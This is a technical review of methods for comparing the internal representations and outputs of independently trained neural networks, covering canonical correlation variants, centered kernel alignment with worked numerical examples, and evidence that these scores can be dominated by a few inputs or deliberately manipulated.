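# Methods for measuring similarity between independently trained models

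## What is compared when two trained models are compared

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. Each number in that result is the activation of one neuron. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs are good. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights. Changing only the seed produces different final weights, often with almost no change in how well the network performs.

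Measures of model similarity quantify how much two trained networks have in common. Researchers use them to find out whether an explanation of how one model works also applies to another, how changing a network's width or training data affects it, and which models differ enough to be worth combining. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 36 measures that work on internal activations and 17 that work mainly on outputs.

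The most obvious method is to match individual neurons, but this works only partly. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. All four had nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 percent on the test photographs. For each neuron in one network, the researchers then looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over the same photographs. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, which means that some neurons had an almost perfect counterpart while others had no close counterpart.

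Counterparts are rarer in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model design, that again differed only in seed. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlation with neurons in the other models beat a random baseline by more than 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 percent) passed, compared with about 4 percent in the small one. They concede that the 0.5 cut-off is arbitrary, and the results depend heavily on it. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the small model and found that 11.3 percent of neurons passed at 0.4, 5.7 percent at 0.5 and 2.4 percent at 0.6. They also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions a great deal, while switching off all the others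 changed them very little. Because the others make up some 94 percent of the neurons, this result needs independent replication.

In the extreme case, two networks can give identical outputs even though no neuron in one matches any neuron in the other. Such pairs are easy to construct, and they show why most measures compare whole layers rather than individual neurons.

### Activation matrices and Gram matrices

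A model's representation of an input is the vector of activations that a chosen layer produces for it. To compare two models, a researcher runs both on the same n inputs, called the evaluation inputs. If the first model's chosen layer has d neurons, its representations form an n-by-d activation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The second model gives a matrix Y, whose rows correspond to the same inputs in the same order but which may have a different number of columns.

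Take a layer with two neurons and three photographs:

| Input | Activations | Centered | Centered, then turned 90° | Centered, then mapped by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| truck | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |

Centering subtracts each column's average from its entries, here 2 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. This removes the part of a neuron's activation that is the same for every input, which carries no information about how the inputs differ.

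The Gram matrix, written XXᵀ, is the n-by-n table of inner products between rows. To find the inner product of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. For the centered photographs, the inner product is 0 for cat and dog, and −1 for truck with either of them. The diagonal entries, which are each photograph's inner product with itself, are 1 for cat, 1 for dog and 2 for truck. So the cat and the dog are closer to each other than either is to the truck. Without centering, every inner product in the example is positive, and the contrast is harder to see.

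The Gram matrix has one row and one column per input, so its size doesn't depend on the number of neurons. A researcher can therefore compare a layer of 500 neurons with a layer of 4,000 on the same inputs without deciding which neurons correspond to each other.

### What a later layer can undo

Rotating the three centered points by 90 degrees, as in the fourth column of the table, changes the activations but not the inner products. The inner product of cat and dog is still 0, and that of cat and truck is still −1. A 45-degree rotation would make each new neuron a combination of both old ones, so neither would have an exact counterpart, but the Gram matrix would still be the same.

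An invertible linear change to a layer's representation need not change what the rest of the network computes, because the next layer's weights can compensate. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument. The next layer multiplies the representation X by its weights W. If X changes to XA, where A is any invertible matrix, and W changes to A⁻¹W, then the next layer computes XAA⁻¹W, which is still XW. For example, A could be a rotation, which A⁻¹ reverses, or a multiplication by 10, which A⁻¹ undoes by dividing by 10. The same cancellation works for any other invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions, squeezes others and shears the whole representation.

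A measure is invariant to a change if the change doesn't affect its score. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of changes that designers of measures consider: reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting, rescaling everything by one factor, applying any invertible linear map, shifting by a constant, and combining a linear map with a shift. Reordering is a special case of rotating or reflecting, which is a special case of applying an invertible linear map. Centering removes the effect of shifts.

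Invariance to all invertible linear maps is too strong a requirement, though some earlier work adopted it because the next layer can undo any such map. In the last column of the table, the invertible matrix A, with rows (1, 0) and (−1, −1), swaps the dog with the truck, so the cat is now near the truck and far from the dog. A measure invariant to all such maps would treat the two arrangements as identical. Kornblith and colleagues prove that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are evaluation inputs, such a measure gives the same score to every representation of full rank (one in which no input's row is a linear combination of the others). This is a practical problem because modern layers are wide.

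Kornblith and colleagues also argue that stretching a direction changes what a network goes on to learn, because gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, learns faster along directions in which the activations vary a lot. Networks trained from different seeds also tend to have similar high-variance directions. They conclude that a good measure should be invariant to rotation and uniform rescaling, but to no other linear map.

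That is a sensible compromise, but the changes it permits don't match those that preserve a real network's outputs. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU layer can't output the rotated photographs in the table, because some of their entries are negative. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes the weight changes that leave a ReLU network's outputs exactly the same, including reordering the neurons and multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor while dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. This rescaling stretches a single column of the activation matrix, so a measure of the kind Kornblith and colleagues recommend will register a difference. Permitting the rescaling as well doesn't solve the problem, because rotations and single-neuron rescalings together generate every invertible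 linear map, including those that put the cat next to the truck.

Sometimes a similarity measure should treat even a rotation as a difference. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright". These representations are useful because of what that axis means, and rotating them removes that meaning from the axis.

Early conclusions about whether networks were similar depended partly on what counted as the same. Li and colleagues found that groups of neurons in different networks spanned common low-dimensional subspaces (sets of directions) even where the individual neurons differed. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), Wang, Hu and colleagues defined an exact criterion for matching subspaces and found that convolutional layers, which are common in image networks, were less alike across random seeds than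 people had generally expected.

### Three questions that sound like one

Similarity between two models can mean that they arrange inputs alike internally, for example by both placing the cat near the dog. Measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two centered Gram matrices, assess this. Similarity can also mean that one model could use the other's representation. Researchers test this by stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained map. It can also mean that the two models give the same answers. Error consistency, for example, measures whether they get the same inputs right and wrong.

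Two networks can give the same outputs but have different internal representations. Braun and colleagues took a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits and altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, displayed together, looked like a picture of two elephants. They did this while keeping the network's predicted digit the same for every image in the training set, so its outputs on those images didn't change even though its hidden activations before and after had little in common. They optimised the weights specifically for this result, so the experiment shows what is possible but says little about what ordinary training produces. Two networks can also share a representation but give different outputs because their later layers differ.

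Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, relate the first two questions. If two representations hold the same information about the input, each can replace the other on any task whose answer depends only on the input. Representations that can replace each other on one particular task may still hold different information, since both may keep what the task requires but discard different irrelevant details. The result assumes the best possible converter and later layers, so it doesn't guarantee that two actual networks with matching representations will give the same answers.

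One representation may be usable in place of another even when the reverse isn't true. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself does the conversion, but the input generally can't be recovered from the output once the layer has discarded information. A stitching test in one direction therefore doesn't show whether stitching would work in the other.

The three questions require different kinds of access to the models. To compare arrangements, a researcher needs both models' activations on the evaluation inputs. For stitching, the researcher must also be able to feed one model's activations into the other's later layers and train a map between them. Comparing answers requires only outputs, although some measures need the probability each model gives to each option as well as its final choice. Developers of closed commercial models typically let customers see text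 and perhaps some probabilities, but not activations, so outsiders can usually use only behavioral measures. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2023) lists getting representations out of such black-box systems among the field's open problems. Cognitive scientists have the same difficulty with people, and work around it by asking them how similar things seem.

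Outputs are easier to compare than internal representations in one respect. Each output has the same meaning in both models (a classifier's third output might mean "truck" in both), so researchers don't have to decide which rotations to ignore. But Klabunde and colleagues point out that two models may agree on a set of inputs largely because those inputs are easy. The same models may disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

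### How independent the models are

Independently trained models are models whose weights come from separate training runs. Two runs may share the architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers), the training data and the developer, and differ only in the random seed. Gurnee and colleagues chose this case because they assumed that a new seed is the smallest possible change, so the similarity they found would be a rough upper bound for larger changes. A researcher can then vary the data, the architecture and the developer in turn. Each step makes a high similarity score more informative, although even models from rival companies may have been trained on much of the same internet text.

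Models fine-tuned from the same parent are not independent. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further, so both models begin with the same weights, and a high similarity score between them may only reflect that shared starting point. Snapshots from different stages of a single training run are not independent either. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an older one's outputs, is harder to classify. The new model's weights come from a separate run, but the training deliberately makes the two models similar.

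### Why a raw score means little

Suppose two spam filters each flag 10 of the same 100 messages, and their verdicts agree on 82. If one filter's verdicts were randomly shuffled among the messages, on average 1 message would get two flags and 81 would get none, so the filters would still agree on 82. Two unrelated filters would agree this often because both let most mail through. Cohen's kappa, a statistic borrowed from studies of human raters, accounts for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the filters agreed on 94 messages, kappa would be (94 − 82)/(100 − 82), or about 0.67.

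The chance level is the score expected when the inputs of one model are randomly re-paired with those of the other. Internal measures also have a chance level, and it can be high. For example, when the centered Gram matrix of the three photographs is compared with a copy in which cat, dog and truck are randomly reordered, the cosine similarity of the two matrices averages 0.8 over the six possible orders, where 1 is a perfect match. With three inputs and two neurons, a score of 0.8 is therefore no evidence that two models are similar.

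Another sensible baseline, besides re-pairing the inputs, is to randomly mix the neurons of one model's layer. Gurnee and colleagues searched tens of thousands of neurons for each neuron's best match, and the best of that many candidates will correlate somewhat with almost anything. They kept the inputs paired, randomly mixed the neurons of the other model's layer (approximately a rotation), and subtracted the best correlation found in the mixed layer. This baseline tests whether the match is specific to single neurons or would appear along any direction in the layer. Re-pairing the inputs tests whether the two models' responses to those inputs are related at all, and two models can easily pass that test but fail the stricter one.

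## Centered kernel alignment and the test of matching layers

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a classical statistical method for relating two sets of measurements of the same items. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to compare layers of deep networks. Two years later, Kornblith and colleagues argued that CCA and its variants were unsuitable for this and proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead.

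### Canonical correlation

If the activation matrices X and Y have centered columns, a weighted sum of either matrix's columns gives one number per input. CCA finds the weights for X and Y that make the two resulting lists of numbers correlate as strongly as possible. This correlation, ρ₁, is the first canonical correlation. The second, ρ₂, is the highest correlation available from weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and the procedure continues until the narrower layer has no more uncorrelated weighted sums. The similarity score is the average of these correlations or of their squares.

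Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is invariant to any invertible linear map of a layer's neurons, because such a map doesn't change which lists of values, one per input, weighted sums of the neurons can produce. Raghu and colleagues wanted this property because it lets researchers compare networks with different architectures, whose neurons have no natural correspondence.

The plain average gives every direction equal weight, and Raghu and colleagues describe a case where this is misleading. Layer A has 50 directions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A's. B's other 150 are noise, while C's other 150 contain useful information. A therefore represents B well and C badly, yet CCA gives both pairs the same score. Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first finds each layer's principal directions, which are perpendicular and ordered by how much the activations vary along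 them. It keeps enough of them to explain 99 percent of the variance and runs CCA on those. Few directions may matter in practice. In a 512-neuron layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 25 directions chosen by SVCCA gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, compared layers at various points in training with the same layers at the end. Many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had settled, which suggested that the directions behind them were noise. Their variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activations:

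PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here xⱼ is the list of neuron j's activations in the first layer, hᵢ is the list produced by that layer's i-th weighted sum (scaled to length 1), and the angle brackets are an inner product. In an artificial test with a known amount of shared structure, the plain average fell as the proportion of noise rose, while PWCCA stayed nearly constant and SVCCA came in between. PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two layers, so comparing X with Y can give a different score from comparing Y with X.

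Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA and found that networks trained on correctly labelled photographs resembled each other more in their later layers than networks trained on randomly shuffled labels did. They also found that wider networks were more alike than narrower ones.

### When a layer is as wide as the evaluation set is large

Kornblith and colleagues' main objection to CCA is that a measure invariant to invertible linear maps, as CCA is, cannot distinguish between wide layers. Suppose two layers X and Y each have as many neurons as there are inputs, and both matrices have full rank. Then X is invertible, and so is A = X⁻¹Y. An invariant measure must give X and XA the same score against any third representation Z. Since XA = Y, X and Y get the same score against Z, whatever the two layers have learned. If the layers have more neurons than there are inputs, extra rows can make both matrices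 square and invertible, and the same argument applies.

Centering lowers the threshold by one neuron, because the entries of a centered column add up to zero, so only n − 1 of them can vary freely. With three photographs, two neurons are enough. In the earlier example, the cat, dog and truck have centered activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second arrangement swaps the dog and the truck, giving (1, 0), (−1, −1) and (0, 1). Both canonical correlations between the two arrangements are 1, as they would be for any other two-neuron arrangement that didn't place the photographs on a line.

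The mean squared canonical correlation can be high by chance even when both layers have fewer neurons than there are inputs. If the inputs are randomly re-paired between the layers, it averages m/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and m is the width of the wider layer, which is at most n − 1. Two unrelated layers of 500 neurons, compared on 1,001 inputs, score 0.5 on average. More inputs would lower this chance level, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are examples in the training set.

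### Building linear CKA

CKA compares the two models' centered Gram matrices instead of matching directions between the models.

The first step is to compute the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The raw activations for the cat, dog and truck were (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 0), so K has the rows (10, 8, 3), (8, 8, 2) and (3, 2, 1).

The second step is to center each Gram matrix by subtracting the row average and the column average from every entry and adding back the overall average. The row averages of K are 7, 6 and 2, and the overall average is 5, so the entry for cat and dog becomes 8 − 7 − 6 + 5 = 0. Doing this for all nine entries gives the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), the same matrix as centering the neurons first. For the arrangement with dog and truck exchanged, the centered L has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

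The third step is to multiply the two centered matrices entry by entry and add up the products, which here gives 7. This inner product is large when the two models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar.

The last step is to divide by the two matrices' norms, where the norm ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. Both norms are √10 in this example, so the score is 7/10:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = 0.7

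CKA lies between 0 and 1. Rotating an arrangement or multiplying all its activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but swapping the dog and the truck lowers it from 1 to 0.7. Random re-pairing gives an average of 0.8 with these photographs, so 0.7 indicates less similarity than the chance average.

Without the division, CKA is, up to a constant, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA equals two older measures, the RV coefficient (1976) and Tucker's congruence coefficient (1951).

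An equivalent formula works with neurons instead of inputs:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The entries of YᵀX are the inner products between each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other. For the photographs, they are 1, −1, −1 and −2, and their squares again add up to 7. This version is faster to compute when there are many inputs and few neurons, because the size of its tables depends on the number of neurons rather than the number of inputs.

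If each layer has a single neuron, with centered activations x and y, the formula reduces to (x·y)² / ((x·x)(y·y)), the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient. The first neurons of the two arrangements have activations (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, 0). Their correlation is 0.5, so their CKA is 0.25. Squaring also removes the sign, so a neuron and its negation have a CKA of 1.

### What the variance weighting does

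CKA can also be written in terms of principal directions. Let uᵢ be the list of the inputs' positions along X's i-th principal direction, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the variance along that direction (up to a constant). Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Then:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) √(Σⱼ μⱼ²))

The mean squared canonical correlation is the same double sum without the factors λᵢ and μⱼ, divided by the width of the narrower layer. So CKA and CCA compare the same directions, but CKA weights each pair by how much variance the directions explain.

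In the first arrangement of the photographs, the main direction has variance 3 and separates the truck from the two animals, and the minor direction has variance 1 and separates the cat from the dog. In the second arrangement, the main direction separates the dog from the other two photographs. The squared overlap is 1/4 between the two main directions and 1/4 between the two minor ones. Each main direction has a squared overlap of 3/4 with the other model's minor direction. CCA adds the four overlaps and divides by 2, which gives 1. CKA weights each overlap by the product of the two directions' variances (9 for the main pair, 1 for the minor pair and 3 for each mixed pair). It then divides the total by 10, which gives 0.7.

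This weighting makes sense if only the high-variance directions matter. When Kornblith and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, the representations just before the output had about ten dimensions in common, the same as the number of classes.

The disadvantage is that differences in low-variance directions barely affect the score. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, altered an image model's representation to match people's judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out, while preserving which pictures were close together. They computed CKA separately for the ten largest principal directions and for the rest. The new representation resembled one fitted to the human judgments alone in the top ten directions, but was closer to the original in the others. A single CKA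 score for the whole representation would not have shown this difference. The weighting by variance also allows one input with extreme activations to dominate the score.

Kernel CKA replaces the inner product with another measure of how alike two inputs are. Kornblith and colleagues tried the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two representations. The kernel is near 1 for close representations and near 0 for distant ones, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. They set σ to a fraction of the median distance, so that rescaling all the activations has no effect. The RBF kernel gave similar results to linear CKA in most of their experiments, and they used the linear version by default.

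### RSA and Procrustes distance

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, people and species. For each of two models, a researcher lists the distances between its representations of every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists. In the first arrangement, the distances for cat–dog, cat–truck and dog–truck are 1.41, 2.24 and 2.24. In the second they are 2.24, 1.41 and 2.24. The correlation is −0.5, although linear CKA for the same two arrangements is 0.7 and CCA is 1. RSA can be negative because a correlation subtracts each list's average. RSA's invariances depend on which distance and correlation the researcher chooses, as Klabunde and colleagues note.

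Procrustes distance measures how far apart two representations, X and Y, remain after the best possible rotation or reflection of one onto the other. It is the minimum of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q, which equals √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*), where ‖XᵀY‖\* is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY (the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions). For the photographs, the singular values are 2.30 and 1.30, so the distance is √(4 + 4 − 7.21), or about 0.89, where zero would be a perfect match. The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values, so the largest ones count for more in CKA than in Procrustes distance. Unlike CKA, Procrustes distance changes if one model's activations double, unless the researcher first scales both matrices to the same norm. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between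 two models is never more than the total distance by way of a third.

### The layer-matching test

To choose between measures, Kornblith and colleagues tested them on a case where they knew the right answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The copies classified 89.4 percent of photographs correctly on average. For each layer in one copy, they found the layer in another copy with the highest similarity score and checked whether it was in the same position. They left out the final output layer, so a random guess among the remaining nine would be right about 11 percent of the time.

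They repeated the test on ten Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to translate from English to German. Each network had 12 sublayers to match, so guessing would succeed about 8 percent of the time. They took the activations at four points within each sublayer, and the last column of the table gives the lowest and highest results.

| Measure | Layers matched, convolutional networks (%) | Sublayers matched, Transformers (%) |
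|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6 | 70.5–76.5 |
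| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3 | 80.8–95.8 |

Linear regression here means the share of variance in one layer that the best linear prediction from the other explains. On the convolutional networks, CKA almost always matched layers correctly, while the CCA variants did at most slightly better than guessing. Changing how much variance SVCCA keeps didn't help. HSIC and CKA differ only in that CKA divides by the norms, so the gap between their results shows how much that division matters.

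CCA with the mean correlation did much worse than guessing, which suggests a systematic bias, and layer width is a likely cause. The first layers of this network have 16 channels at each of 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 neurons if each position counts separately. Several later layers have 4,096 or fewer. For the 50,000 training photographs, the formula for random re-pairing gives a layer of 4,096 neurons a mean squared correlation of about 0.33 with an unrelated early layer, but only 0.08 with an unrelated layer of its own width. Wide layers therefore have an advantage as possible matches, regardless of what they represent.

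The Transformer results fit this explanation. All the sublayers have the same width, and the researchers compared them on 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words). CCA with the mean squared correlation beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, since the architecture and the task also changed, but it shows that CCA doesn't always fail. Later accounts have tended to leave out this result. For example, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) summarize the test by saying that CKA identifies the corresponding layers and the other measures don't.

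CKA revealed a pattern in the Transformers that CCA did not. The sublayers alternate between two types, and CKA showed that sublayers of the same type were more similar just after the network rescales each neuron separately. That rescaling doesn't affect CCA, so its scores were identical before and after it.

A measure passes the test if it ranks the corresponding layer above the others when two networks differ only in seed. Passing doesn't establish what a given score means. A measure could pass with 0.9 for the right layer and 0.8 for the others, or with 0.3 and 0.2, and in neither case would passing be a reason to call the networks similar. Passing also doesn't show that one network could use the other's representation. Csiszárik and colleagues found that CKA scores didn't reliably indicate how well two networks performed when joined together.

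The test also assumes that layers in the same position should be the most alike. This is plausible for copies of one architecture, but a measure could pass partly by detecting the architecture instead of what the network has learned. Kornblith and colleagues have some evidence that CKA does not just detect the architecture. Trained networks had much lower CKA similarity to untrained ones than to each other, even when the trained networks had learned from different sets of photographs. They also made a network eight times deeper and found that, as measured by CKA, more than half of its layers were nearly the same as the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, since their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

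Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, give more reason for caution. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 of them on each of three simple tasks, such as remembering the last signal on each of three channels. They varied the architecture, activation function, width, regularization (a penalty on large weights) and seed. All the networks learned their tasks, but SVCCA scores grouped them by architecture and activation function. In some cases a trained network was more similar to an untrained one of the same architecture than to a trained one of a different architecture. The researchers relied mainly on SVCCA, but CKA grouped the networks in much the same way.

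## How a single input can decide a CKA score

CKA weights each principal direction by its variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so an input ten times as far from the mean as the others contributes a hundred times as much as each of them. A few such inputs, or even one, can raise or lower a CKA score almost regardless of how the two models represent the other inputs.

### Five inputs on a line

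Suppose each model's layer has a single neuron, so CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons' activations. On five inputs, model A's neuron has activations (−1, 1, −1, 1, 0) and model B's has (−1, −1, 1, 1, 0). Both lists average zero, and their products (1, −1, −1, 1, 0) add up to zero, so CKA is 0.

If the fifth input moves to 10 in both models, each average rises to 2, and the centered lists become (−3, −1, −3, −1, 8) and (−3, −3, −1, −1, 8). Their inner product is 80, and the fifth input contributes 64 of it. The inner product of each list with itself is 84. CKA is therefore (80/84)², or 0.91, although the models agree no better than before about the other four inputs.

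An extreme input can also give a low score to two models that otherwise match perfectly. If both models place five inputs at (−1, 1, −1, 1, 0), CKA is 1. Moving the fifth input to 10 in only one model lowers CKA to 0.05. Smaller moves also lower it substantially, since moving that input to c gives a score of 1/(1 + c²/5), which is 0.56 at c = 2 and 0.17 at c = 5.

### Moving part of a representation

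Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out the general case for layers of any width. They take a centered representation, copy it, and shift some of the inputs in the copy by a distance c, all in the same direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²] × √D

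Here ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, m is their mean, and the average is over the squared lengths of all the original representations. D is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio:

D = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, D is k. If one direction has nearly all the variance, D is close to 1.

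The limit is usually small because a long shift makes the copy almost one-dimensional. The only large difference left in the copy is between the inputs that moved and those that didn't, and the original is unlikely to separate its inputs that way. If just one of n inputs moves, and it started at a typical distance from the center, the limit is √D/(n − 1). With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension D of 25, the limit is 0.0005.

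Davari and colleagues tested this on artificial data first. They drew 10,000 points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 from a second cube beside it, then moved the second cube away in a random direction. Points within each cube kept their positions relative to one another, and the cubes stayed separate. Linear CKA between the original and shifted points quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel fell in the same way at wider bandwidths. It didn't fall at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, but that bandwidth matched layers least well of the RBF versions in the test by Kornblith and colleagues.

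Researchers took a convolutional network's last-hidden-layer representations of 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, the dataset it was trained on. They shifted the representations of one whole class in a direction that didn't cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted sets dropped to almost 0, even though a single linear classifier still sorted both with more than 90 percent accuracy. Moving the representation of just one image also lowered CKA, but it had to move much farther.

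A shift like this can leave a network's outputs unchanged. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to the shift, that layer maps the shift to zero, so all later activations stay the same.

### Changing the scores of a working network

Because these shifts were artificial, Davari and colleagues also used training to change the scores. They started from a trained CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 85.9 percent and computed CKA between every pair of its layers. They then trained it further with one objective that kept its outputs close to those of the original network and another that pushed the table of CKA scores toward a target they had chosen.

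| Target | Accuracy after linear CKA was changed (%) | Accuracy after RBF CKA was changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity between first and last layers | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| High similarity between all layers | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Low similarity between all layers | 85.4 | 84.3 |

Researchers were able to train networks so that the table of CKA scores between layers, plotted as an image, looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. In the last hidden layer of a network trained for high similarity between all layers, they found that a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest. Nothing in the training objective explicitly required this subset shift.

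The evidence that behavior stayed the same comes mostly from accuracy. Two networks can both score 85 percent and still get different images wrong, although the output objective makes large differences unlikely. The experiment also compares layers within one network. Its result applies to independently trained models because the formula for each score is the same, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such shifts. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA or on the work that relies on it, since these transformations may never occur in many applications. They urge more caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was made, as with pretrained models downloaded from the internet.

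A high CKA score can also mislead. One experiment compared a network trained on correct labels with one that had memorized random labels and one that was untrained. CKA was high in the early layers, even though the filters (the small patterns of weights that a convolutional layer applies across an image) looked completely different. This alone is weak evidence against CKA, because different filters can produce similar arrangements of images. Simple classifiers trained on those layers gave stronger evidence by showing that the features weren't equally useful.

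### Block structure in large networks

Dominant inputs also arise naturally. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks, which have shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, at many depths and widths, and computed CKA between all pairs of layers in each network. In the larger networks, many consecutive layers were very similar to each other, which appeared as a bright square in plots of the scores. They called this the block structure. It depended on the network's size relative to its training data, since narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

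Inside the block, a single principal direction accounted for most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. This explains the high scores. When CKA is written in terms of principal directions, all terms but one become negligible as the main direction's share of the variance in each layer approaches 1. CKA then reduces to ⟨u₁, v₁⟩², the squared overlap of the two layers' main directions. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the main direction from the representations, the block almost disappeared.

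A 2022 follow-up by the same researchers found that a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics cause the block structure, according to Davari and colleagues. The main direction is then largely the difference between those few images and all the others.

This matters most when comparing training runs. Nguyen and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture and different seeds. In small networks without a block, corresponding layers were similar across seeds. In large networks, layers outside the block were somewhat similar, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar, and the researchers concluded that the block representations are unique to each model. If a few images dominate the layers inside the block, however, a low score may reflect only how each network represents those images, and is weak evidence that the networks represent the thousands of others differently.

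The block partly reflected real redundancy among its layers, as their high CKA suggested. Classifiers trained on successive layers inside it improved very little, and removing some of those layers barely changed the network's accuracy. A dominant direction can therefore reflect a real property of a network even if it summarizes the whole representation poorly.

One response is to limit how much any input can contribute. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) proposes a kernel that relates each input only to its nearest neighbors and gives every input the same total weight. With this kernel, the block structure disappeared for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. In benchmark tests, the new measure did best on image networks, while CKA did best on language models.

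### Why large components count for so much

The same weighting operates when no single input is extreme. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, calculated what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one principal component of a representation (the inputs' positions along one principal direction). CKA between the original and the altered version is approximately the sum of the squared variances of the untouched components, divided by the sum for all components:

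CKA ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

For comparison, they use normalized Bures similarity, which is ‖XᵀY‖\* divided by the norms of X and Y. It is closely related to Procrustes distance, and it falls in proportion to the variance itself:

NBS ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ

Suppose a layer has one component with variance 10 and ten components with variance 1, so the ten small components hold half of the total variance. With many inputs, replacing all ten with noise lowers NBS to about 10/20, or 0.5, but lowers CKA only to about 100/110, or 0.91. Two representations can therefore have a CKA of 0.91 even if they have nothing in common across half of their variance.

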